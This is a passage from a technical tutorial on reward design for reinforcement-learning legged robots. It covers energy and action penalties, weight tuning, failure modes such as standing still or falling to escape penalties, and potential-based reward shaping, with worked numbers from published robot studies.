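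*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues, 2023) uses this arrangement on a small four-legged robot, with $\lambda$ = 0.3 radians and $K_p$ = 3 newton metres per radian. Suppose the robot's weight bends a joint 0.3 radians away from its default angle while the action is zero. The motor produces 0.9 newton metres of torque to hold the joint there, and the squared action is 0. Now suppose the policy moves an unloaded joint 0.3 radians from its default angle with an action of 1. Once the joint is at rest there, the torque is zero and the squared action is 1. A penalty on squared action would therefore apply only in the second case, even though only the first requires torque.

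Keeping a robot near a sensible pose can be useful, and a designer can encourage it explicitly with a separate penalty. Aractingi and colleagues, for example, penalise the joints' distance from their starting angles. The constant $\lambda$ also affects the size of a squared-action penalty. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the action needed to reach the same target, so the same movement incurs four times the penalty.

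*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) also uses target angles and trains one policy for up to 50 legged robots. Its reward has separate terms for deviation from the default pose, squared torque, positive power, change in action and second difference, but no penalty on the size of the action.

This reward penalises abruptness much more than effort. Perfect tracking of the commanded speed and turning rate earns 3 units. On the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, moving every joint's target by 0.3 radians in one step incurs a change penalty of 3, which cancels that reward. If the joints haven't yet moved, the jump adds about 6 newton metres of torque at each one. A torque of that size incurs a squared-torque penalty of only about 0.014. The paper is about designing robot bodies and doesn't set out to test these penalties, so it shows current practice but not that the weights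 are right.

### Torque, power and heat

Squared torque and mechanical power are both plausible measures of effort, but they can differ greatly for the same behavior. When a robot holds a crouch without moving, its joints produce torque at zero speed, so its mechanical power is zero, yet its motors still get hot. Heat in an electric motor grows with the square of the torque, so a squared-torque penalty discourages the crouch, while a mechanical-power penalty doesn't.

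Penalizing mechanical power also leads to different control than penalizing squared torque. At a given joint speed, mechanical power is proportional to the size of the torque, so for a policy that sets torque directly, penalizing it acts like a penalty on the absolute value of the action. By the argument from Pontryagin's principle, the best torque is then zero or full in either direction, and the threshold for applying torque is lowest where the joint barely moves. A squared-torque penalty gives graded torques instead. A designer who replaces squared torque with mechanical power because it is closer to real energy use may therefore get more abrupt switching, unless another term discourages it.

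For Solo12, Aractingi and colleagues penalise the power that the motors lose, using a formula fitted to the actual motors:

$$P_{\text{loss}} = \tau_f\,\dot q + \frac{(\tau + \tau_f)^2}{4.81}, \qquad \tau_f = 0.0477\,\mathrm{sign}(\dot q) + 0.000135\,\dot q.$$

The motor needs the torque $\tau_f$ to overcome friction in the joint. The first part of the loss is friction and the second is heat in the motor's coils. The loaded joint in the earlier example, which holds 0.9 newton metres without moving, loses about 0.17 watts as heat. This formula contains squared torque, so it favours graded actions, and it measures the penalty in watts instead of arbitrary units. It doesn't count the useful work that the motor does on the robot's body.

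Earlier robots were often trained with separate penalties on torque, joint velocity and joint acceleration instead. The researchers compared the two approaches in simulation by commanding the robot to run forward at 1.5 metres per second for five seconds.

| Penalty used in training | Average power | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| No power penalty | 17.7 W | 0.079 m/s |
| Power penalty, weight 1.0 | 13.7 W | 0.092 m/s |
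| Power penalty, weight 2.0 | 12.0 W | 0.121 m/s |
| Separate torque, velocity and acceleration penalties | 15.5 W | 0.122 m/s |

A power weight of 1.0 reduced power by 23 per cent and increased the speed error by about 16 per cent. The separate penalties did worse on both measures. In the last two rows, the speed errors are almost equal, but the policy with the single power penalty uses 23 per cent less power.

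This result favours the power penalty, but it is less decisive than it looks. The test measured power, which only one of the two rewards penalised directly. The outcome also depends on how well the researchers tuned the three separate weights, and they report that tuning one weight was easier than tuning three with different units. Policies trained with the separate penalties varied a lot between runs. Still, easier tuning is an advantage, and a designer who cares about battery life has good reason to penalise estimated power use.

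### The sign of mechanical work

The designer of a power penalty also has to decide how to count negative power. When a joint pushes in the direction it is moving, $\tau\dot q$ is positive and the motor adds energy to the body. When it resists the motion, as a knee does on landing, $\tau\dot q$ is negative and the motor absorbs energy. Suppose a joint delivers 30 watts for a tenth of a second and then absorbs 20 watts for another tenth. The signed total is 1 joule, the positive work is 3 joules, and the absolute total is 5 joules.

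Penalising the signed total power rewards the robot whenever its joints absorb more energy than they supply, because subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward. With correct physics, the robot can't keep earning this reward on level ground. At a steady speed, its body ends each stride with the same energy it started with, so its joints must supply at least as much energy as they absorb, to replace the energy lost to impacts and friction. But simulators only approximate contact with the ground. If a foot sinks slightly into the floor and the simulator pushes it out too hard, the error adds energy to the robot. The joints can absorb that energy and earn reward on every stride.

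Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, penalize the absolute value of the work so that the policy can't earn reward by exploiting errors in the contact simulation. This was a precaution, not a response to a measured exploit. As printed, their formula sums over joints before taking the absolute value, so one joint that adds 10 watts and another that absorbs 10 would together incur no penalty. Taking the absolute value at each joint before summing would give a total of 20 watts.

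Zhang and colleagues penalise absolute power but cap the penalty at a fixed maximum, which leaves another gap. Once the penalty reaches the cap, using more power doesn't increase it, so it provides no incentive to choose a large burst over an enormous one.

In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) object to penalising the absolute value of power because it discourages useful braking as much as active pushing. A humanoid needs to absorb energy to steady its torso and to redirect its body from one leg to the other. They penalise only positive work and give no reward for negative work, so the agent can't exploit negative work as it could under a signed-power penalty.

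### Cost of transport

Choi and colleagues judge the result by cost of transport, which is the work divided by the robot's weight and the distance it covers. At 1.0 metre per second, their baseline humanoid, a 33-kilogram Unitree G1, had a cost of transport of about 0.45, or roughly 147 joules per metre, with 107 from positive work and 40 from negative work.

Cost of transport divides the energy a robot uses by its weight and the distance it travels. Dividing by weight makes robots of different sizes comparable, and dividing by distance removes the advantage that standing still has under an ordinary effort penalty. Two properties make the measure better suited to testing a robot than to training one. First, it grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so a robot that has just begun to learn could receive an enormous penalty for a stumble. Choi and colleagues exclude episodes shorter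 than half a metre from their results for this reason. Second, it varies with speed, so a policy can appear more efficient only because it runs at a different speed from the one commanded. Where speeds differed, Choi and colleagues compared policies within narrow ranges of the speed actually achieved.

Combining a positive-work penalty with a reward for staying within a broad range of speeds lowered the cost of transport by 5.9 per cent at 1.0 metre per second in simulation, with five training runs per condition. The speed-range reward alone made no significant difference, which suggests that the penalty caused the reduction. The baseline reward already included an effort penalty, so this improved on ordinary practice.

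Both extra terms faded to zero before training ended, so the robot finished training under the baseline reward. It still walked more efficiently than robots that had never had the additional penalty. The temporary penalty must have changed which gait the learner found, since it can't have changed which gait was best under the final reward. The full method, which also tilted gravity early in training to imitate a downhill slope, saved 9.7 per cent at the same speed. On the physical robot, it saved 4.5 per cent in forward walking, which was within the variation between trials. The saving reached 16.3 per cent when both the method and its baseline also learned from recordings of human walking.

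## Setting the weight and recognising when it is too high

The critical weight, above which standing still becomes the best policy, gives a rough upper limit on the penalty weight. The useful range below it depends on the robot and the other reward terms, so designers mostly find it by experiment.

### A procedure for choosing the weight

Training software often plots only the total reward, which hides what each term contributes. A designer should log each term separately, both as the weighted value that enters the reward and in its own units, such as watts or radians.

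Before training, the designer can also use the reward function to score three fixed behaviours: a competent policy (an older controller will do), a robot that stands still, and a robot that falls over immediately. The competent policy should score highest, and scoring it also shows how large each term is when the robot does the task well.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) gives an example of such a log, from a tuning study in which an AI agent ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot under loose human direction. In the best run, the robot earned about 6 of a possible 7 for tracking the commanded speed and 2.7 of a possible 3.5 for tracking the turning rate. The largest penalty, on contact forces, was about 0.4, or 5 per cent of the tracking reward. The energy penalties worked out below are between 6 and 22 per cent.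 This pattern comes from a few papers and nobody has tested it as a rule, but it is a reasonable place to start.

A penalty close to zero in the log may still matter. In the same run, the penalties on body height and tilt fell almost to zero because the robot had learned to hold its body level. The only way to find out whether such a penalty is still needed is to remove it and train again.

The next step is to sweep the weight over orders of magnitude, for example zero and 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the starting value, with several random seeds for each. Small steps waste runs, because behaviour may hardly change over a wide range and then change abruptly. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) tested weights of 0.1, 10 and 50 on a set of penalties for exceeding a robot's operating limits, and only the weight of 10 produced a stable trot. A designer who started at 0.1 and doubled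 the weight each time would need seven more runs to get past 10.

The designer should then compare the runs by task measures such as speed error, energy per metre and number of falls. Total reward is not comparable between runs with different weights, because changing a weight changes the scale of the total. When Khandelwal and Gupta's agent raised the two tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the velocity error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. Multiplying 153.4 by 8/7 gives about 175, so the larger weights alone can account for the increase.

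### What energy weights do to a gait

An energy penalty can change which gait a robot uses as well as how hard its motors work. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, with the reward

$$r = -20\,\lvert v_x - v^*\rvert - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^\top \dot q + 20\,v^*.$$

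Here $v_x$ is the forward speed, $v^*$ the target speed, $v_y$ the sideways speed and $\omega$ the turning rate. The product $\tau^\top\dot q$ is the total mechanical power of the joints, and the last term is a survival bonus.

Each of the three target speeds had its own policy, trained with the same reward weights. The reward had no term for gait, yet the robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 with diagonal legs moving together, and bounced at 1.5 with all four feet in the air for about half of each cycle. Without the energy term, the robot tapped its feet rapidly at all three speeds, which could burn out real motors.

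The table compares the energy these policies used in simulation with the energy used by model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the robot. The robot receives a reward of 20 for each metre per second of speed, and the last column gives the energy penalty as a share of that reward.

| Target speed | Gait | Learned policy | Model-predictive control | Energy penalty as share of speed reward |
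|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 J/m | 87.0 J/m | 6% |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 J/m | 77.2 J/m | 8% |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 J/m | 93.9 J/m | 18% |

The learned policy used 65 per cent less energy than the planning method when walking but only 3 per cent less when bouncing. The planning method was not designed to save energy in its leg movements, so the comparison shows how much energy a controller can waste when nothing discourages it, not that learning is better than planning.

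The energy penalty did not produce these gaits on its own. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs with the same reward ended in tilted, unstable gaits, and the good gaits emerged only on slightly uneven terrain. Fu and colleagues also tried to train a single policy for all speeds, but it learned only to walk and trot, so they had to start its training by having it imitate the three separate policies.

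Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, attribute part of this difficulty to the penalty on power. Power varies with speed, so a weight that suits one speed may be wrong for another. They divide power by the amount of movement instead:

$$R = \left(R_{\text{motion}} + \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{\sum \lvert\tau\rvert\lvert\dot q\rvert}{1000\,\lvert v_x\rvert + 500\,\lvert\omega\rvert}\right)\right) e^{-R_{\text{aux}}}.$$

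The robot earns a reward of up to 1 for tracking the commanded speed and up to 0.5 for turning at the commanded rate. The weight $\alpha$ multiplies an energy reward between 0 and 1, and $R_{\text{aux}}$ contains penalties for collisions, jerky actions and a tilted body.

Liang and colleagues advise making the energy weight, $\alpha$, comparable to the weight on the motion reward, based on tests with a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. With $\alpha = 0$, the robot bounced at every speed. At 0.5 it still used much more energy than at 1.0. At 1.0, a single policy changed gait as speed increased, from a four-beat walk to a two-beat walk, then a trot, and finally a trot with all four feet briefly off the ground. At 1.5, the robot stopped moving whenever the commanded speed was above 1.9 metres per second. A weight of 1.0 also worked on a simulated ANYmal C, another four-legged robot.

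Their guideline has a similar effect to Fu and colleagues' weight, although it sounds much stricter. A gait that uses 150 joules per metre earns 0.86 of the energy reward, so at $\alpha = 1$ it loses only 0.14, while it can earn 1 for tracking speed.

The formula also helps to explain why a weight of 1.5 is riskier. Perfect speed tracking adds at most 1 to the reward, while inefficient movement can lose at most $\alpha$. At a weight of 1, even a wasteful gait that tracks the command perfectly earns at least as much as standing still. At 1.5, such a gait earns less than standing still if it uses more than about 1,100 joules per metre. That is about twelve times what the A1 used when bouncing, so the difference would matter mainly for clumsy gaits early in training. The formula is undefined for a robot at rest, so these comparisons assume that the code gives such a robot the full energy reward.

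The shape of the tracking reward may matter more, because it is nearly flat when the robot is far from the commanded speed. Under a command of 1.9 metres per second, a robot that speeds up from rest to 0.1 metres per second gains less than 0.00001 in extra reward, so a policy that has stopped moving gets almost no reward for starting again. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

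### Comparing weights between papers

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) rewarded a small four-legged robot for distance travelled minus 0.008 times the energy used. They did not tune the weight because a wide range of values worked. Kordos and colleagues also used a weight of 0.008, but applied it to power and subtracted the result from a tracking reward of at most 1.5 per step.

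The weights are easier to compare as break-even energies. A weight's break-even energy is the energy per metre above which moving earns the agent less reward than standing still.

| Reward | Energy weight | What moving adds, before the energy penalty | Break-even energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 0.008 | 1 per metre | 125 J/m |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.04 | 20 per metre per second, up to the target | 500 J/m |
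| Kordos and colleagues, commanded speed 1 m/s | 0.008 | about 0.98 per step | about 123 J/m |

Fu and colleagues' weight is five times the other two, but their break-even energy per metre is four times as high. A designer who copies a weight from another project can first calculate the break-even energy and compare it with what the new robot uses. Heavier robots need more energy per metre, so the energy weight usually has to change with the robot. When Kordos and colleagues moved from the Unitree Go2 to two other four-legged robots, they scaled the energy weight according to mass, and both robots learned an efficient trot.

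### Trading energy against difficult terrain

Kordos and colleagues swept the energy weight for a Go2 that could sense the terrain around it. Higher weights steadily lowered cost of transport on flat ground, but the robot also progressed less far through a series of increasingly difficult terrains. They chose 0.008 as the strongest penalty they tested that still let the robot cross difficult terrain well. These are the results for that weight and for no energy penalty, with 12 training runs each in simulation:

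| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport on flat ground, simulation | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Terrain level reached, simulation | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Speed error, simulation | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Successful crossings of two steps and a ramp, real robot | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

In simulation, the policy trained with an energy penalty weight of zero did best on rough terrain, but on the physical robot it failed every attempt at the hardest course. It used a bounding gait that left no foot on the ground for about a quarter of the time, so small timing errors mattered more. When the researchers delayed its actions by 20 milliseconds in simulation, its speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, compared with a rise from 0.19 to 0.26 for the policy trained with the penalty. A weight sweep should therefore include tests with the delays and disturbances that the real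 robot will face.

The robot learned to walk at every weight in the sweep, perhaps because the researchers raised the weight gradually, over 12,000 training iterations. A rough calculation shows why this might help. The Go2 has a mass of about 15 kilograms, so the bounding gait's cost of transport of 1.18 is about 174 joules per metre. This is above the break-even energy of 123, so at the full weight bounding would earn less than standing still. The trot uses about 41 joules per metre and loses only 0.33 of its 1.5 tracking reward. As the weight rises, bounding remains better than standing until the weight reaches about 70 per cent of its final value, so the robot has time to find a gait that uses less energy.

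### When a posture penalty becomes too strong

Posture penalties can improve performance on the task itself, because a robot with a steady body can follow commands more accurately. Khandelwal and Gupta's agent tried weights of −5, −7, −10 and −12 on penalties for deviations in body height and tilt. Velocity tracking improved up to −10 but became much worse at −12, a penalty only 20 per cent larger.

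A posture weight of −10 had also been too high earlier in the same study. With −10 on both height and tilt and −0.1 on contact forces, every episode ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. The same posture weight later worked best, after the agent had cut the contact weight to −0.01 and increased the rewards for tracking.

The exact threshold is probably specific to this robot and simulator. Some training runs froze before finishing. Repeated runs of the best setting gave the same error to three decimal places, which suggests that they shared a random seed and so show little about how much results vary by chance. The paper also contradicts itself on whether an earlier increase in the tracking weights lowered or raised the velocity error.

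### Standing still

A robot may do nothing even when the penalty is below the critical weight and the best policy is to move. This can happen in Continuous Mountain Car, a small test problem in the Farama Foundation's library. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to reach a flag on the hill. Each step subtracts 0.1 times the squared action from the reward, with actions between −1 and 1, and reaching the flag adds 100.

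Reaching the flag earns 100, and full force subtracts 0.1 per step. An episode lasts at most 999 steps, so the total penalty is at most 99.9. Without discounting, reaching the flag therefore always earns more than doing nothing, which earns zero. A car that arrives after 100 steps at full force earns 90. With a discount factor of 0.99, full force is still better than doing nothing if the car arrives within about 240 steps.

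But every push lowers the return until the learner first reaches the goal, as in the sparse-reward tasks with an action cost. Actions chosen uniformly at random lower the return by about 33 over a full episode, so the quickest way to improve it is to push less. Halving the weight halves this loss, but pushing less still improves the return. The remedy is better exploration, or no penalty until the car has reached the flag for the first time.

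Fu and colleagues' robot also learned to stand still, after about 500 of its 15,000 training epochs, before it began to walk. It could improve from there because its tracking penalty shrank at a constant rate as it approached its target speed, so even a small forward movement earned more than standing still. In Mountain Car, by contrast, the car gets no reward for partial progress.

A survival bonus makes standing still more attractive. Ant, a four-legged robot in the same library as HalfCheetah, receives 1 for each step it hasn't fallen, plus its forward velocity, minus 0.5 times the sum of its eight squared torques. If it stands still for 1,000 steps, it earns about 1,000. Torques chosen uniformly at random subtract 1.33 per step on average, which is more than the bonus. Early in training, an agent can therefore improve quickly by keeping still, and a return near 1,000 may look like progress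 to someone who sees only the learning curve.

Starting to walk then means risking the bonus. Suppose a gait adds $x$ per step, after the action cost, and has a probability $h$ of a fall on each step. With a survival bonus $b$ and a discount factor of 0.99, walking is better than standing if

$$\frac{b + x}{0.01 + 0.99h} > \frac{b}{0.01}, \quad\text{or}\quad x > 99\,h\,b.$$

With Ant's bonus of 1, a half-trained gait that adds 0.3 reward per step is worth using only if it falls less often than about once in 330 steps. With a bonus of 0.25, the same gait would be worth using even if it fell about once in 83 steps.

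Inaction can also come from the learning method. Khandelwal and Gupta's agent trained two methods on the same terrain with the same reward. One learned to walk with a velocity error below 0.3. The other completed most of its episodes by standing still, with an error above 1.4. Since one method learned to walk under this reward, the other's failure doesn't show that the penalties were too high. Survival rate is also a poor measure on its own, because standing still can keep it high.

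### When old penalties hold back a trained robot

Penalties that helped a robot learn to walk can hinder it when it later has to adapt. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) fitted shoes to a Unitree Go2 robot and adapted an existing walking policy to them. The original policy had been trained with a 15-term reward, including terms for speed, posture, gait and smoothness. For the adaptation they kept only the two tracking terms, because with the others included, the robot stood still or walked too cautiously. They report this as an observation and give no figures.

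The original tracking term may have contributed to the problem. If that robot stands still when the command is 0.3 metres per second, it earns $\exp(-0.3^2/0.25)$, or 70 per cent of the reward for tracking speed. It also earns the full posture reward and avoids the penalties for jerky movement. During adaptation, Tsuruhara and colleagues made the tolerance proportional to the commanded speed, so that standing still earned almost nothing. They also multiplied the weight on speed tracking by ten, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the old penalties.

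With the new reward, the robot's speed in simulation rose from 67 to 93.5 per cent of its barefoot level after the equivalent of ten minutes of practice. On four other types of footwear, the share of runs with a fall dropped from 55 to 6 per cent, although the adaptation reward had no penalty for falling. The measure of jerkiness rose by only 9 per cent.

Dropping the penalties was probably safe because the researchers froze the original network and let the adaptation change its behaviour only within fixed bounds. In a single test without those bounds, the robot again reached only about 67 per cent of its barefoot speed. The researchers attribute this to a shortcut for avoiding falls. The robot still loses its future tracking reward when it falls, so it can become overcautious even without explicit penalties.

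### Falling to escape the penalties

Where a fall ends the episode, a high penalty can give a robot the same incentive as the agent in Irpan's story that left the room. Suppose a robot earns −0.2 on an average step. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing for a long time is worth

$$-0.2\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{-0.2}{1 - 0.99} = -20.$$

If the robot falls within ten steps, it loses about 1.9 and then nothing more. Falling is therefore better by about 18.

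Fu and colleagues' reward would have this problem without its survival bonus. Every other term is a penalty, so even a perfect walk would have a negative return, and falling at once would be better. The bonus exactly cancels the tracking penalty of a robot at rest, so standing still earns zero and moving forward efficiently earns a positive reward.

Even when the best policy has a positive return, a robot may learn to fall quickly before it discovers how to walk. An untrained robot moves badly and incurs many penalties, so its average reward may be negative.

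Frequent falls alone don't prove that a robot has learned to end episodes early to avoid penalties. In the failed run with harsh posture and contact penalties, Khandelwal and Gupta's robot ended every episode by hitting the ground, with a mean reward of −0.85. The penalties may have made falling worthwhile, or the robot may never have learned to balance. If episodes get shorter during training while the return rises, the robot is probably gaining by ending them. To tell the two explanations apart, the designer can also check whether the trained robot falls sooner than one that takes no action.

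### Remedies and their side effects

A survival bonus and a termination penalty (a single deduction when the robot falls) both make falling less attractive. For a task without a time limit, they are almost the same remedy. If the robot receives a bonus $b$ on each step until it falls at step $T$, the total bonus is

$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

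The term $b/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ when the robot falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 per step has the same effect on the best policy as a termination penalty of 20, which is just enough to offset the loss of 0.2 per step in the earlier example.

The two remedies affect learning differently because the learner receives the bonus at every step but the termination penalty only when it falls. The bonus's total value also changes with the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.995, continuing at −0.2 per step is worth −40, so a fixed penalty of 20 would no longer be enough. A bonus of 0.2 per step would still work, since it is equivalent to a penalty of 40.

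Both remedies can make a robot too cautious. Tsuruhara and colleagues' original reward, for example, subtracts 200 for a fall, so a 1 per cent chance of falling on a given step subtracts 2 on average, as much as perfect tracking of speed and turning would add. A survival bonus also causes a problem in tasks that end with success. If a robot receives 1 per step while it is active and 50 for reaching a goal, it gets more reward by never reaching the goal, because the bonus alone is worth up to 100 at a discount factor of 0.99.

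Another remedy is to clip each step's total reward at zero, so that it is never negative. Continuing is then never worse than falling, but the learner can no longer distinguish a bad step from a much worse one. Clipping can also favour concentrating bad behaviour in short bursts. Suppose a robot receives 3 per step for tracking. If it incurs a penalty of 2 on each of two steps, its reward over both is 2. If it instead incurs a penalty of 4 on one step and none on the other, its reward over both is still 2 without clipping, but 3 with clipping.

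Liang and colleagues avoid the flat region by multiplying the reward by $e^{-R_{\text{aux}}}$. A penalty of 1 leaves 37 per cent of the reward and a penalty of 2 leaves 14 per cent, so the total stays positive and a worse violation still reduces it. However, the penalties matter less when the robot is doing badly at its task, because there is less reward to reduce.

The designer can also start with small penalties and raise them during training. Hwangbo and colleagues did this in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), keeping the velocity term at full strength while gradually increasing the weight on the other costs. The robot can then learn to move before efficiency and smoothness matter much. But a falling return no longer means the policy is getting worse, because the reward is changing. The robot may also keep a gait it learned early, even if another would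 earn more under the final weights.

Bohlinger and Peters combine several of these remedies. If $c$ is a number that rises from 0 to 1 as the policy improves, their reward has the form

$$r = \max\big(\text{tracking} + c\,(0.05 - \text{penalties}),\; 0\big) + 0.05\,c.$$

Penalties can cancel the 0.05 survival bonus inside the brackets but not the one outside, so a robot whose clipped reward is zero still gains slightly by staying up. The height that counts as a fall also drops as $c$ rises. At $c = 1$, when the penalties reach full strength, a low body no longer ends the episode, so the robot can't escape the penalties by falling.

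Clipping weakens the large penalty on changes in action in this reward. On the Go2, a 0.3-radian change in action cancels a perfect tracking reward. A 0.6-radian change incurs four times the penalty, but the clipped reward is zero in both cases. Because the schedule's $c$ depends on performance, a policy that stops improving may never face the full penalties, so the designer should record the final value of $c$ with the results.

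### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands still | The penalty exceeds the critical weight, or the learner hasn't found the task reward | Score a competent policy. If it earns more than standing still, improve exploration or start with a lower weight; if not, lower the final weight |
| The robot stops only at high commanded speeds | The energy penalty is too strong at those speeds, or the tracking reward is nearly flat far from the command | Plot each reward term against commanded speed |
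| The robot ignores slow commands | The tracking tolerance is too wide | Calculate what a motionless robot earns at the lowest commanded speed |
| Episodes get shorter while the return rises | The average reward per step is negative | Divide the average reward by $1-\gamma$ and compare the result with the return from falling |
| The robot rarely falls but moves too cautiously | The survival bonus or termination penalty is too large | Halve it and compare both speed and falls |
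| Total reward rises but task measures don't improve | A change in weights altered the reward's scale | Divide each logged term by its weight |
| The robot taps its feet or bounces at every speed | The energy weight is too low | Raise it tenfold and compare energy per metre |
| Brief, violent movements persist despite a large penalty | Clipping hides the worst violations | Count the steps on which the reward is clipped |
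| The gait gets worse late in training | A rising penalty has passed its useful range | Test saved policies from several stages on the same task measures |
| The robot does well in simulation but fails on hardware | The gait leaves too little room for timing errors | Add a delay of about 20 milliseconds in simulation |

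## Adding guidance that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none on the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earned as much as riding 40 metres straight towards the goal.

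Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for approaching its goal because an agent that earns nothing until it arrives may never find the goal. An extra reward of this kind is called a shaping term. An action cost is instead meant to reduce wasted effort, even after the robot has finished learning. A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether a term would still be needed if the learner already knew the best policy. If so, the term is supposed to affect what the best policy is. A shaping term is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged, but the bicycle's shaping term changed it.

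### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping term that never changes which policies are best. The designer first writes a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher for more promising states. The shaping term for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

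where $\gamma$ is the learner's own discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns extra reward, and moving back loses it again.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping terms over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. With discounting, the sum is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

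The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next one, so the whole sum collapses to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The first of these two terms disappears if the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. It also disappears if the episode never ends, because $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero (provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded). The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the agent's starting state. It shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

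This holds for bad policies as well as for the best one. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. If a policy's return is 3 below the best with the shaping term, it is also 3 below the best without it. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

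### A worked loop

Klassen illustrates the bicycle problem with four states in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each step left or right gives a reward of −1, the step from state 4 into the goal gives 100, and rewards are not discounted. To help the agent find the goal sooner, a designer might add 3 to the reward for each step to the right between the four states. Alternatively, the designer could give states 1 to 4 potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0.

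| Behaviour | No shaping | 3 extra for each step right | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One step left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Step from state 4 into the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| One step right and one step back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight from state 1 to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |

With the simple bonus, each round trip between two states earns 1. An agent that makes 100 round trips before finishing earns 206, and one that never finishes can earn any amount. With the potential-based term, a step right still earns 2, so the agent gets the same encouragement. But a step left takes away the 3 that the step right added, so the agent loses 2 on each round trip, as it did originally.

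(Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 instead of 0. The trip from state 1 then earns 106, but every route to the goal gains the same 9, so this is harmless here.)

The simple bonus changes the best policy only when the discount factor is above about 0.995. At 0.99, shuttling forever from state 4 is worth about 49, so entering the goal for 100 is still better. At 0.999, shuttling is worth about 499. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted could therefore make a harmless bonus harmful. The potential-based term has no such threshold, provided that the designer also updates $\gamma$ in the shaping term.

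### What the converse claims

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also claim that the potential-based form is necessary. Any other transformation, except multiplying the reward by a positive constant, may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. This means that for every shaping term that isn't potential-based, there is a task where it changes the best policy.

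Such a term can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. In the earlier one-torque model, full torque was the best action both with no penalty and at a penalty weight of 0.5. The converse is about what a designer can guarantee without knowing the task. A designer who knows the task has more freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* extends the theorem by characterising the full set of transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task. For example, lowering the reward for an action that was already worse than the alternatives leaves the best policy unchanged. But to use that freedom, the designer has to know which actions are worse, and this is usually what the training is meant to find out.

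### Progress rewards and action costs

HalfCheetah's forward reward is the distance the robot moves forward in a step divided by 0.05 seconds. This equals the change in a potential, defined as 20 times the robot's horizontal position in metres. Without discounting, the forward rewards over an episode therefore add up to 20 times the robot's net forward distance. A cheetah that runs 10 metres forward and 10 metres back gets a total of zero from this term, so it can't gain reward by running back and forth the way the bicycle did by riding in circles.

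In HalfCheetah, however, forward reward is the objective, because the task has no destination. The theorem requires the final potential to be the same for every policy, and here it depends on how far the robot got. A robot that finishes 250 metres ahead of where it started earns 5,000 from this term, and one that lies still earns 0. If the episode instead ended at a flag 10 metres away that the robot had to reach, every robot that reached it would earn the same 200 for progress, whether it walked straight there or wandered. The progress reward would then only help the robot learn the way.

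Discounting complicates this slightly. If the designer rewards plain progress, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and the learner discounts, then

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

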